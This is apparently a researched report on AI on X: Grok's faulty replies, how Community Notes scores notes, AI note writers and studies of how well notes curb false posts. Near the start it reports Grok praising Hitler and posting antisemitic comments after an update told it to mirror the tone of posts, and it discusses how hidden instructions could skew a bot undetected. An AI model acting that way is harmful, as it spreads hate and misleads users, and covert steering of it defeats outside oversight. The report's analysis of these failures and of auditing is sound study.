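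Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI apologized on 12 July and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the update made Grok susceptible to other users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

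In both the July failure and the case of the misdated protest video, Grok relied too much on what was already on X. The harm from such a fault grows quickly. At the rate DFRLab recorded in June, Grok would publish about 75,000 posts in 16 hours, although most of them might have nothing to do with the fault.

People noticed the May and July changes quickly because the replies were irrelevant or offensive. An instruction to trust one group of news outlets slightly more than another would be much harder to notice. The replies would still look like ordinary fact-checks, and an occasional wrong answer would not seem unusual from a bot that already contradicts itself.

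### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read Grok's public replies and the prompts that xAI publishes, but they cannot confirm that Grok is using those prompts at a given moment. The July fault was in the code that supplied Grok's instructions, so someone reading the published prompt might not have found it. Outsiders also cannot see which posts and web pages Grok retrieved before answering unless it names them, and most of its replies do not.

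Researchers can detect changes in a chatbot's answers by asking it the same questions repeatedly. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a benchmark that has put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID. The chatbots were often accurate, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects, but some presented outdated policies as current. The testers would notice if an answer suddenly changed, but the cause could be new instructions, a new model or a new page in the search results.

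Tests for political bias also cannot show whether xAI intended the bias they find. Forum AI found that when Grok's answers failed its neutrality test, they leaned right four times as often as left.

Full Fact wants independent auditors to have access to the companies' systems. For a reply bot, the most useful records would be the model version, the instructions in force and the sources retrieved for each answer. With such records from October 2025, an auditor could have found every reply that relied on the unapproved note, and X could have sent a correction to everyone who received one of those replies.

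## How AI-written Community Notes are selected and how people rate them

An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the unapproved note that apparently misled Grok about the Boston protest, and later acknowledged the mistake, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. At the time, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, and within a year AI accounts were writing more than half.

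In the studies so far, volunteers have rated AI notes about as favourably as human ones or somewhat more so. There is much less evidence on whether the AI notes are accurate.

### The bridging formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original bridging algorithm while Community Notes was still a Twitter pilot. They had 45 weeks of data, in which 7,544 people had rated notes. Their model predicts the rating that person *u* would give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

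predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for lenient people, so approval from someone who rates almost every note as helpful counts for less. The factors fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are opposed, which lowers it. The note term, iₙ, is the approval that leniency and shared viewpoints cannot explain. X uses it as the note's score and displays the note only if the score passes a threshold.

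The program calculates the values that best reproduce the ratings people have given, without using any data on their politics. People who tend to approve of the same notes therefore end up with similar viewpoint factors. In practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns.

In a simplified example, two notes each receive ratings from ten people, eight of whom find the note helpful. Every rater is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), left-leaning raters have a viewpoint factor of −1, right-leaning raters have a factor of +1, and the overall mean is 0.3.

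| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Both camps give Note A an average of 0.8, which the formula reproduces with a note term of 0.5 and a viewpoint factor of 0 (0.3 + 0.5). The left gives Note B a 1 and the right gives it a 0. Only a note term of 0.2 and a viewpoint factor of −0.5 fit both ratings, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. If the threshold for the note term is 0.4, X displays Note A but not Note B.

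More approval from the left would not raise Note B's note term. If 80 left-leaning people approved the note and the same two right-leaning people rejected it, 98% of its ratings would be helpful, but its note term would still be 0.2. The note would have passed an earlier Birdwatch rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful.

Wojcik and colleagues also showed notes to representative samples of Twitter users. People with different party affiliations found the selected notes helpful, and people who read them were less likely to agree with the misleading claims. The effect was comparable to that of journalists' fact-checks.

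### Why a note needs many ratings

A note could easily get a high score by chance from two or three early approvals, so the program applies a penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the penalty stays the same however many ratings a note has, while the evidence pulling the score away from zero grows with each rating.

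For example, suppose that *n* people's ratings imply a note term of 0.5 on average, and that the penalty has a weight of 5 (an invented figure). Ignoring viewpoint, the program sets iₙ to the value that minimises n(0.5 − iₙ)² + 5iₙ². That value is 0.5 × n ÷ (n + 5), which is 0.25 with five ratings, 0.40 with twenty and 0.45 with forty-five. Even if its ratings stayed equally favourable throughout, the note would need twenty of them to reach a threshold of 0.4.

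In practice, a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X displays it and at least five before X marks it "Not Helpful", according to Miller and colleagues. In June 2026, 54% of the notes marked "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing.

The other 46% had at least ten ratings and still no verdict, so the label "Needs More Ratings" is somewhat misleading. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, describes a filter that blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. Such a note may have dozens of ratings, most of them positive, and still need approval from raters on the other side. *Briefing*, an article by DiResta with Indicator's editors (2026), reports that 88% of all notes have the "Needs More Ratings" status and that the share has been fairly stable for three years.

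### How X admits and limits AI writers

AI writers propose notes through an interface (API) that X opened to the public. Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can apply, using an X account that is not already a contributor. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic tests of the account's 50 most recent notes before it can submit any for rating:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
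- A program that detects harassment and abuse must clear at least 98% of them.
- Another program, ClaimOpinion, predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether the notes are true. A link can also open without supporting the note, as with the three links in the Boston note. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an independent bot with a stricter check, which reads the linked page and uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the text supports the note.

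Of 65 accounts that started the entry process, 32 published notes for rating. X then limits how many notes each can submit a day based on its "hit rate", which is the number of displayed notes minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by the total number of its recent notes. For the main calculation, X leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that writing about obscure posts does not lower a bot's hit rate. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If at least eight of a bot's last ten verdicts were "Not Helpful", its limit falls to two notes a day.

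These limits are strict compared with how notes written by people perform. Among those with at least ten ratings or a verdict, X displays 10.4% and marks 9.0% "Not Helpful", a hit rate of 1.4%. A bot with that hit rate would be limited to about five notes a day.

People can write a note on any post they see, but X gives AI writers lists of posts to choose from. The shortest list averages 428 posts a day and is limited to posts where several users have requested a note. The longest has about 24,000 and includes posts with much weaker signs of doubt, such as a user asking "@grok is this true?". These questions may lead to some notes, even if Grok also makes people less inclined to request them. To use the longest list, a bot's displayed notes must outnumber its "Not Helpful" ones by at least 100 over 90 days.

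A bot with a longer list can also write notes sooner. In June 2026, the median age of posts was about three hours on the longest list and ten hours on the shortest. New bots start with the shortest list, so by the time they see a post, people may already have written notes and begun rating them.

### X's own AI writer

X's Community Writer program uses two versions of Grok. One has extra training on past notes and ratings to write the kind of notes people have found helpful. First, a separate model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note and drops many of the others. Both versions of Grok can then search the web and X, and can skip a post if it seems accurate or they cannot find good sources.

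Other programs screen the drafts. One compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Another looks at screenshots of the post and the linked pages. If a note says a video is old, the screenshots must show exactly the same video in its earlier context. This rule would presumably have stopped the Boston note.

After submitting notes, the program checks their ratings every minute and deletes any note that seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000. X eventually displayed about 3,600, or 1.5% of the drafts and 9% of the submissions.

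Miller and colleagues emphasise that the Community Writer saves volunteers' time. Its notes made up 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes but received only 22% of ratings. Much of the saving probably comes from deletion, since a note deleted after three bad ratings receives no more. However, this also means that three or four early raters can get a note deleted before people with other views have seen it.

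X also runs a pilot in which AI and people write a note together. In the system studied in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a language model drafts a note on a flagged post, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it.

### A field test of one AI writer

Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast first searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then filtered out about 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 7% because there was too little evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and the system checked each note's links, length and ClaimOpinion score before submitting it.

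The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 of those posts had notes from both. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

Raters at the political centre scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters (9.5 points) but only 1.2 points among right-leaning raters, a difference that may well be due to chance. The simple percentages support Li and Bakker's description of the AI notes as more popular across the political spectrum, but the model that accounts for differences between notes and raters gives little evidence of an advantage on the right. This matters because a note can't make up for missing approval on the right with extra approval from the left.

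The AI notes' advantage was also smaller when the same people rated both kinds of note on the same post. In nearly 22,000 comparisons, people gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time.

X labels AI notes on the rating form, so the ratings may partly reflect what people think of AI. Experiments elsewhere found that the label makes little difference on average, but the participants were not volunteers who write notes themselves, and such volunteers might resent competition from AI.

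AI notes did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. They had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest giving the AI writer tools for checking these posts, such as reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. Full Fact found the same weakness with pictures and videos when it tested chatbots during the 2026 Iran war.

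Raters can tick reasons for their rating. On posts with both AI and human notes, they credited the AI notes with good sources more often (58% compared with 51%). In less favourable ratings, they called 15% of AI notes and 22% of human notes argumentative or biased. But they said 37% of AI notes were not needed, compared with 26% of human notes, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

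R Street found the same fault among AI writers in general. In one example, a note correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Another note correctly stated that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Both notes would pass a fact-check, but neither corrected anything that mattered.

### Why AI notes appeared less often in one study and more often in another

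Although the AI notes in the field test were rated better than the human notes, 13.1% of them reached the public, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. By contrast, R Street found that across the whole platform from September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers but only 8.9% of human notes.

R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", which is the share of notes with a final verdict ("Helpful" or "Not Helpful") that were displayed. This excludes notes marked "Needs More Ratings". The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. Li and Bakker did not use this measure, but their percentages are enough to calculate it.

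| | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | AI verdict success rate | Human verdict success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker (one AI writer, same set of posts) | 13.1% | 18.0% | 92% | 81% |
| R Street (24 AI writers, whole platform) | 18.0% | 8.9% | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The AI notes in the field test were probably shown less often because they tended to come later than the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. Under the invented penalty used earlier, a note that would score 0.46 without the penalty would score 0.37 with 22 ratings and 0.42 with 51, so it would pass a threshold of 0.4 only with 51 ratings. When AI and human notes came at about the same time, Li and Bakker found no sign that the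 AI notes received fewer ratings.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes now scored slightly higher on average than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18). X would have displayed 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low because this method discards most of the ratings.

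R Street's larger gap seems to come mainly from the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, which tend to be widely seen and so attract raters. People write about anything, including spam and obscure posts that few raters see. In the field test, both wrote about posts from X's lists. People's notes in that test reached the public about twice as often as human notes do in general, and exactly as often as the AI notes in R Street's data. The match is partly a coincidence, because the periods and AI writers differ, but it suggests that much of the AI advantage would disappear if both wrote about the same posts.

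The figures for human writers also include some automation. R Street identified AI writers by their official enrolment, so it would presumably have counted an account called Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe as human. According to CJR, that account has made more than 50,000 notes in a year warning about deceptive websites, without using the official interface.

R Street reports that AI and human notes take about the same time to get a verdict, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. This is consistent with the timing explanation, because R Street measured from when the note was written, not from when the post appeared. An AI note written ten hours after the post that took another six hours to get a verdict would still reach readers much later than a human note written promptly.

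The verdict success rate helps separate notes that raters rejected from notes that hardly anyone rated. But it leaves out notes that many people rated without agreeing, which are surely failures in a system that depends on agreement. A writer could have a perfect rate even if most of its notes divided people along party lines. A bot can also raise its rate by deleting notes before they get a "Not Helpful" verdict, as X's program does.

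R Street estimates that about 6,200 more AI notes would have appeared if people had fully rated the 7,040 that received too little attention. This assumes that the neglected notes would have done as well as those with verdicts. They probably would have done worse, because people may skip notes that seem unnecessary, and unnecessary notes are the main complaint against AI writers. The estimate also ignores the time that volunteers would have had to take from other notes to provide the extra ratings.

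### A few accounts write most of the notes

The share of displayed notes written by AI grew very quickly in spring 2026. The figures below come from different analyses, which do not all count the same accounts.

| Period | Accounts counted | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (CJR) | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street) | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
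| First three weeks of May 2026 (Indicator) | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| September 2026 (DiResta) | X's six accounts | 55% |

*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the bot, Zesty Walnut Grackle, published 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November, more than any other contributor.

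In May, Indicator described the people behind the leading bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. X's preprint and published code later showed that the company ran most of them. By September, X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of notes by AI writers. Twitter had created the programme so that users rather than the company would decide what counted as misinformation, and DiResta argues that X has now taken back much of that power.

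X's AI-written notes do not seem better than other bots' notes. Counting deleted notes, about 9% reach the public, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. X's advantage is mainly scale. It can produce 240,000 drafts a month, and it is usually the first AI writer to reach a post. It can also search X's posts freely, while outsiders must pay for the same access.

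DiResta's bot for the midterm elections looks for requests for notes about US elections. Several models choose the posts, draft the notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before the bot submits it. Election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but the bot may not be able to retrieve it. Access to X's posts would solve part of the problem, but DiResta would have to pay for it.

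Miller and colleagues answer some of these concerns. They write that the Community Writer runs separately from X's internal systems, uses only the public interface and has to meet the same entry tests and limits as other bots. Equal rules do not remove the difference in resources, but X has also released the program's code, so outsiders can inspect how it chooses posts and screens drafts. They cannot do the same for Grok's replies.

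Relying on one program also means its errors can recur across many notes. The Community Writer uses Grok models, and Li and Bakker's system used Grok to find evidence. A reader who sees a displayed note and then asks Grok about the post could therefore get the same mistake twice. People sometimes rely on Grok for their notes too, and 2.6% of their notes in the field test linked to it.

### Whether AI notes add to human ones

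X reports that the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% in the year after it began allowing AI writers. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI notes add to people's work instead of replacing it. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a displayed note had proposed notes only from AI writers, and 30% had proposed notes only from people.

The 42% could mean that people would have ignored those posts, or that they saw a good AI note and did not bother to write another. Miller and colleagues favour the second explanation, which would mean that AI notes replaced human ones on at least some posts.

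Displayed notes written by people appear to have fallen by at least 16% in the year after AI writers arrived, even though the total rose. For every 100 notes X displayed a day before then, it displayed about 186 a year later. X's six AI accounts wrote about 55% of those, or 102, which leaves 84 for people and other bots combined. This is only an estimate, because the two sources cover slightly different weeks. AI notes may have replaced some of the human ones, but volunteers were already leaving before AI writers arrived, which could explain the fall on its own.

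R Street found that people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, which is evidence that AI was not rapidly displacing them. But AI's share was still fairly small then, so the period since April would be a much better test.

### Fact-checkers' objections

Professional fact-checkers generally accept AI as an assistant but do not want it to publish notes without human oversight. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them, from organisations working in 41 countries, for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, and X admitted its first AI writer only in September, so the fact-checkers' views concern the idea of AI-written notes and their own experience with AI more than the notes now on X.

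They worried about invented sources, bias and wrong answers that sound confident. Some also said that companies develop these systems in one part of the world and use them everywhere, so a bot may misunderstand a claim that depends on local politics or language. They also had doubts about the human side of Community Notes, because contributors are anonymous and unpaid, and a partisan minority might decide what counts as helpful.

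The evidence on sources is more favourable to AI than the fact-checkers expected. Li and Bakker found that websites cited in AI notes had higher Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for factual reporting than those cited in human notes (3.48 compared with 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5). However, these ratings cover only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, partly because they exclude social media. They also apply to whole websites, so they don't show whether the cited page supports the note.

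AI note writers depend on news organisations and fact-checkers for much of their evidence. Reuters was the most cited site in the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study, and Snopes appeared in 3.9% of them, compared with 0.7% of human notes. If these organisations did less original reporting, AI writers would have less to cite, even if their models improved.

Bozkurt and colleagues propose dividing the work by risk. AI would sort claims and help with drafting, volunteers would handle simple cases such as an old photograph presented as new, and professionals would investigate complex or dangerous claims. They also recommend that platforms pay fact-checkers for this work. The people they interviewed have a financial interest in that advice, but it addresses a real weakness, since volunteers can hardly be expected to judge a technical claim from two sentences and a link.

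X says that people still decide which notes appear, and its bots indeed cannot publish a note without approval from people who usually disagree with each other. CJR found that raters had blocked several bad AI notes, including one written as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Indicator that users clearly value AI notes, citing the growing number of them on X. That number also depends on how many notes X's bots submit, so it is weak evidence of what people value.

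Raters can only choose among proposed notes, though. X's program selects which posts to write about and which drafts to discard, which affects coverage before anyone votes. The model that selects posts is trained to find those likely to get a displayed note. If raters regularly split over election rumours, such a model could learn to avoid them. In June 2026, the longest list of candidate posts contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a displayed note, but only 55.8% remained after the model's selection.

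### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

The best direct evidence that notes are accurate comes from a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which covered only notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that nearly all those it examined were accurate. Miller and colleagues give the figure as 97%, while *Needs More Ratings* (2026) gives it as 98% and adds that medical professionals judged the notes. The result may not apply to AI notes on a war or an election, because vaccines have an unusually large body of published research and the notes predate AI writers.

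The three main studies of AI notes, by Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues, measured whether raters approved of the notes. None had experts check whether the displayed notes were true. Raters do consider accuracy. In the field test, they marked the note as incorrect in 24% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes and 23% of those of human notes. However, they may miss a plausible error, especially if the note links to a source such as Reuters.

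Whether people reliably reject false notes matters more as developers get better at predicting approval. X trains its AI writer on notes that people liked, screens its drafts for likely approval and deletes those with poor early ratings. These steps should improve accuracy if people reliably reject false notes. But if raters sometimes reward a calm tone and a respectable source more than the facts, the steps will increase approval more than accuracy.

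Accurate notes can also go undisplayed. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread on X that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press results page taken while the page was updating. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta reports that people and AI writers submitted fifty notes correcting the claim, and X displayed none of them. The notes did not fail for lack of evidence, since the Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials had all disputed the allegations. DiResta attributes the failure to raters who could not agree even on verifiable facts.

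In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Community Notes algorithm on simulated notes and raters. It suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes and was highly sensitive to biased raters. These results depend on how the researchers modeled the raters, but there has been a similar case on X. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "Helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status within about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this account's channel and another.

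"Helpful" status is better evidence that a note is acceptable to raters who usually disagree than that it is true, and lacking that status is only weak evidence that a note is false. Researchers could measure accuracy by having fact-checkers assess a random sample of AI and human notes, some displayed and some not, without knowing who wrote them or how people had rated them. That would show how often X displays false notes and how many accurate ones it leaves out. X already publishes the notes and their ratings, so the study would mainly require the fact-checkers' time.

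## What a Community Note does to a false post and how many posts get one

People repost a misleading post far less once a Community Note appears under it. The average drop was 46% in one large study and 61% in another. But notes usually appear after most of the reposting has happened, so a note reduces a post's total reposts by only about 12 to 15%. Most false posts probably never get a note. AI writers can propose notes sooner and on more posts, but people still have to rate them, which takes hours.

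### Reposts after a note appears

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how the post would have spread without it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X with proposed notes from March to June 2023, recording each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of these posts. For each one, the researchers combined posts whose notes never appeared into a weighted average that closely matched the noted post's history until its note appeared. This average, called a synthetic control, stands in for the same post without a note.

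Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears. At the same age, one post without a note had 800 reposts and another had 1,300. A weighted average of 60% of the first and 40% of the second also gives 1,000. If that average reaches 1,400 two days later and the noted post reaches 1,200, the estimated effect of the note is 200 fewer reposts. The real calculation matched several measures over as much as 12 hours and could draw on 1,000 posts for each comparison.

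| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The totals run from the post's publication to 48 hours after the note. Views fell much less than reposts, since someone who reads the note and decides not to repost has still seen the post. However, those later readers also see the correction. The published averages imply that about 1.0 million of a noted post's 2.73 million views came after the note, so roughly 63% of views came without it. (A few enormous posts raise these averages.)

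The main worry with this method is that something other than the notes may have slowed the spread of the noted posts. If a news outlet debunks a claim, for instance, that may lead raters to approve a note and users to stop reposting. Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis with comparison posts whose proposed notes had also scored well, and reached the same conclusions. They also ran it as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, so the noted posts were not already losing reposts unusually fast.

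In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) used a different method and a larger sample of 237,180 English-language posts with proposed notes from October 2022 to June 2024. Users had reposted these more than 431 million times. The researchers matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that didn't, then compared how reposting changed in the two groups. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average, and the reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

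The gap between 46% and 61% seems to come mostly from the period each study covers. The first version of the larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), estimated a reduction of 62.0% overall, 24.5% for posts from the first month and 70.5% for posts from the last. Its monthly estimates for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied were between 45.6% and 55.2%, so the two methods roughly agree.

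Twitter's own randomised test during the pilot found a smaller effect, with 25 to 34% fewer likes and reposts among people who saw the notes. Because people were assigned at random, this is the best evidence that notes themselves change behaviour. But the test measured individual decisions, and the effect on a post's overall spread can be larger, because someone who doesn't repost it also keeps it from others who might have passed it on.

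### Where notes work best

Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes cut reposts by 68.2% among users who had never interacted with the post's author and by 58.6% among those who had. Slaughter and colleagues found that noted posts spread through shorter chains of reposts, which is consistent with a weaker effect on the author's followers. Notes may therefore reduce reposts less when the author is a politician or celebrity with a loyal audience. Notes reduced reposts by about the same amount among users on the left (62.5%) and the right (62.6%).

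In the 2024 version, notes reduced reposts somewhat less for political posts (57.8%) than for other posts (63.6%). Slaughter and colleagues found reductions of 46 to 51% for posts with pictures or videos and 38% for text alone, with some of the largest effects coming from notes about altered media. AI note writers have shown no clear advantage on AI-generated content, so they may add least on the kinds of posts where notes have the largest effect. Other differences between these kinds of posts could explain part of the pattern.

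### Deleted posts

A note can also lead the author to delete the post. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the display threshold, and found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3% (103.4% in the paper's 2024 version).

The 94.3% increase is in the odds of deletion, so the number of deletions rises by less. If 10 in 100 authors would delete their post anyway, the odds are 10 to 90, and raising them by 94.3% means about 18 in 100 delete. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a separate study in which authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when only contributors could see it. Both results suggest that public correction gets some false posts removed, although authors who receive notes do not post misleading material less often afterwards.

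### The cost of delay

Most of a post's reposts happen within hours. In Chuai and colleagues' data, noted posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours, while the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Slaughter and colleagues divided noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column below shows the share of reposts that were still to come when the note appeared, calculated by dividing the reduction in all reposts by the reduction in reposts after the note.

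| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Late notes have less effect mainly because most of the post's spread has already happened. In the group with the slowest notes, views after the note were 13.6% higher than expected and replies were 27.0% higher, which suggests that a note can draw attention to an old post. Likes and reposts still fell, so the extra attention was probably not approval.

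Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced a noted post's total reposts by 14.9% on average. This average gives small and large posts equal weight. In absolute terms, noted posts had 1,792 reposts, 19% fewer than the predicted 2,222.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no detectable fall in reposts or likes when notes became public. They studied tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. Twitter began showing notes to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. Engagement with fact-checked tweets fell after the December expansion, but it fell for accurate tweets too, and the decline disappeared when the researchers looked only at authors whose tweets contributors had fact-checked both before and after it.

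This result is compatible with the large effects found since, because it covers misleading tweets in general, including those that never got a note. If a note cut later reposts by 25%, about the estimate for the first month, and appeared with a quarter of a tweet's reposts still to come, the tweet would lose about 6% of its reposts. If 15% of misleading tweets had a displayed note, total reposts of misleading tweets would fall by less than 1%. Repost counts vary so much between tweets that a study could easily miss a change that small.

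The researchers also compared tweets with and without displayed notes and again found no effect. They were looking for a difference of perhaps 6%, which is still small. Later studies had a great advantage because they recorded reposts over time and could separate those made before the note from those made after it.

### Notes on election claims in 2026

The share of false posts that get a note is harder to measure than the effect of a note, because it requires a list of false posts that doesn't depend on whether someone proposed a note. Nobody has such a list for all of X, but NewsGuard made a partial one for the 2026 US midterms. It found that 93.1% of the posts it examined had no note, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. One of the posts examined claimed that New York and California had made it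 illegal for voters to show identification.

AFP reports that 13 posts had notes. If those were the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard examined about 188 posts. The posts spread 27 false claims, and posts about 23 of those claims had no notes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The 13 posts with notes therefore seem to cover the other four claims. Elon Musk promoted at least four false claims, and none of his posts promoting them had a note.

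NewsGuard's analysts identify and debunk false claims, then look for posts that repeat them, so these posts are not a random sample of the false posts on X. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the AFP report gives neither the sample size nor the dates of the review. The results came out almost two weeks before the election, so some posts may have received a note later, though a note that late would have prevented few reposts.

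Coverage is probably better on less partisan subjects, where raters agree more easily. Election claims are difficult for a system that depends on agreement, as the fifty undisplayed notes about the Los Angeles primary showed. But these claims were also prominent enough for NewsGuard to track, so contributors had ample opportunity to notice them.

Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 209 of 283 misleading posts about US elections (74%) displayed no accurate note, as Fortune (2024) reported. The gap between the 26% that did display one and the later figure of 7% doesn't show that coverage fell as AI writers took over, because the two organisations chose their posts separately. The 2024 wording also suggests that contributors had already written accurate notes on the posts in that sample, and such posts are more likely to display a note than posts nobody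 has tried to correct.

In the data up to June 2024, only 10.1% of proposed notes ever appeared publicly on X, but some posts had several notes and some notes defended the post. About 15% of posts with any proposed note had one displayed. These figures leave out false posts for which nobody proposed a note, so the share of all false posts with a displayed note was presumably lower.

Low coverage may also mislead readers. If they come to expect notes on false posts, they may take the absence of one as a sign that a post is true. Slaughter and colleagues say they cannot test for this with their data. In NewsGuard's sample, more than 13 posts had no note for each post that had one, so even a small effect of this kind could offset much of the notes' benefit.

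### Meta's notes before the same election

The midterms were the first nationwide vote since Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States. Meta publishes only the notes displayed in the previous 24 hours, so Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected them every day from 4 October to 3 November. In that time, 6,519 notes appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, or about 210 a day. A Meta spokesperson gave a daily average of 240, so the collection is probably fairly complete.

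A language model classified 1,669 of the notes, about a quarter, as being about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of them. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks, so the system corrected fewer false claims than there were notes.

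Meta's system started very small but has grown quickly. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) cites a Meta executive's statement that 900 notes became visible in the first six months of the American launch, or about five a day. Over a similar length of time, Meta added fact-check labels to about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The numbers are not directly comparable because software can attach one fact-check to thousands of copies of a post, but this ability is a large part of what the older fact-checking system offered.

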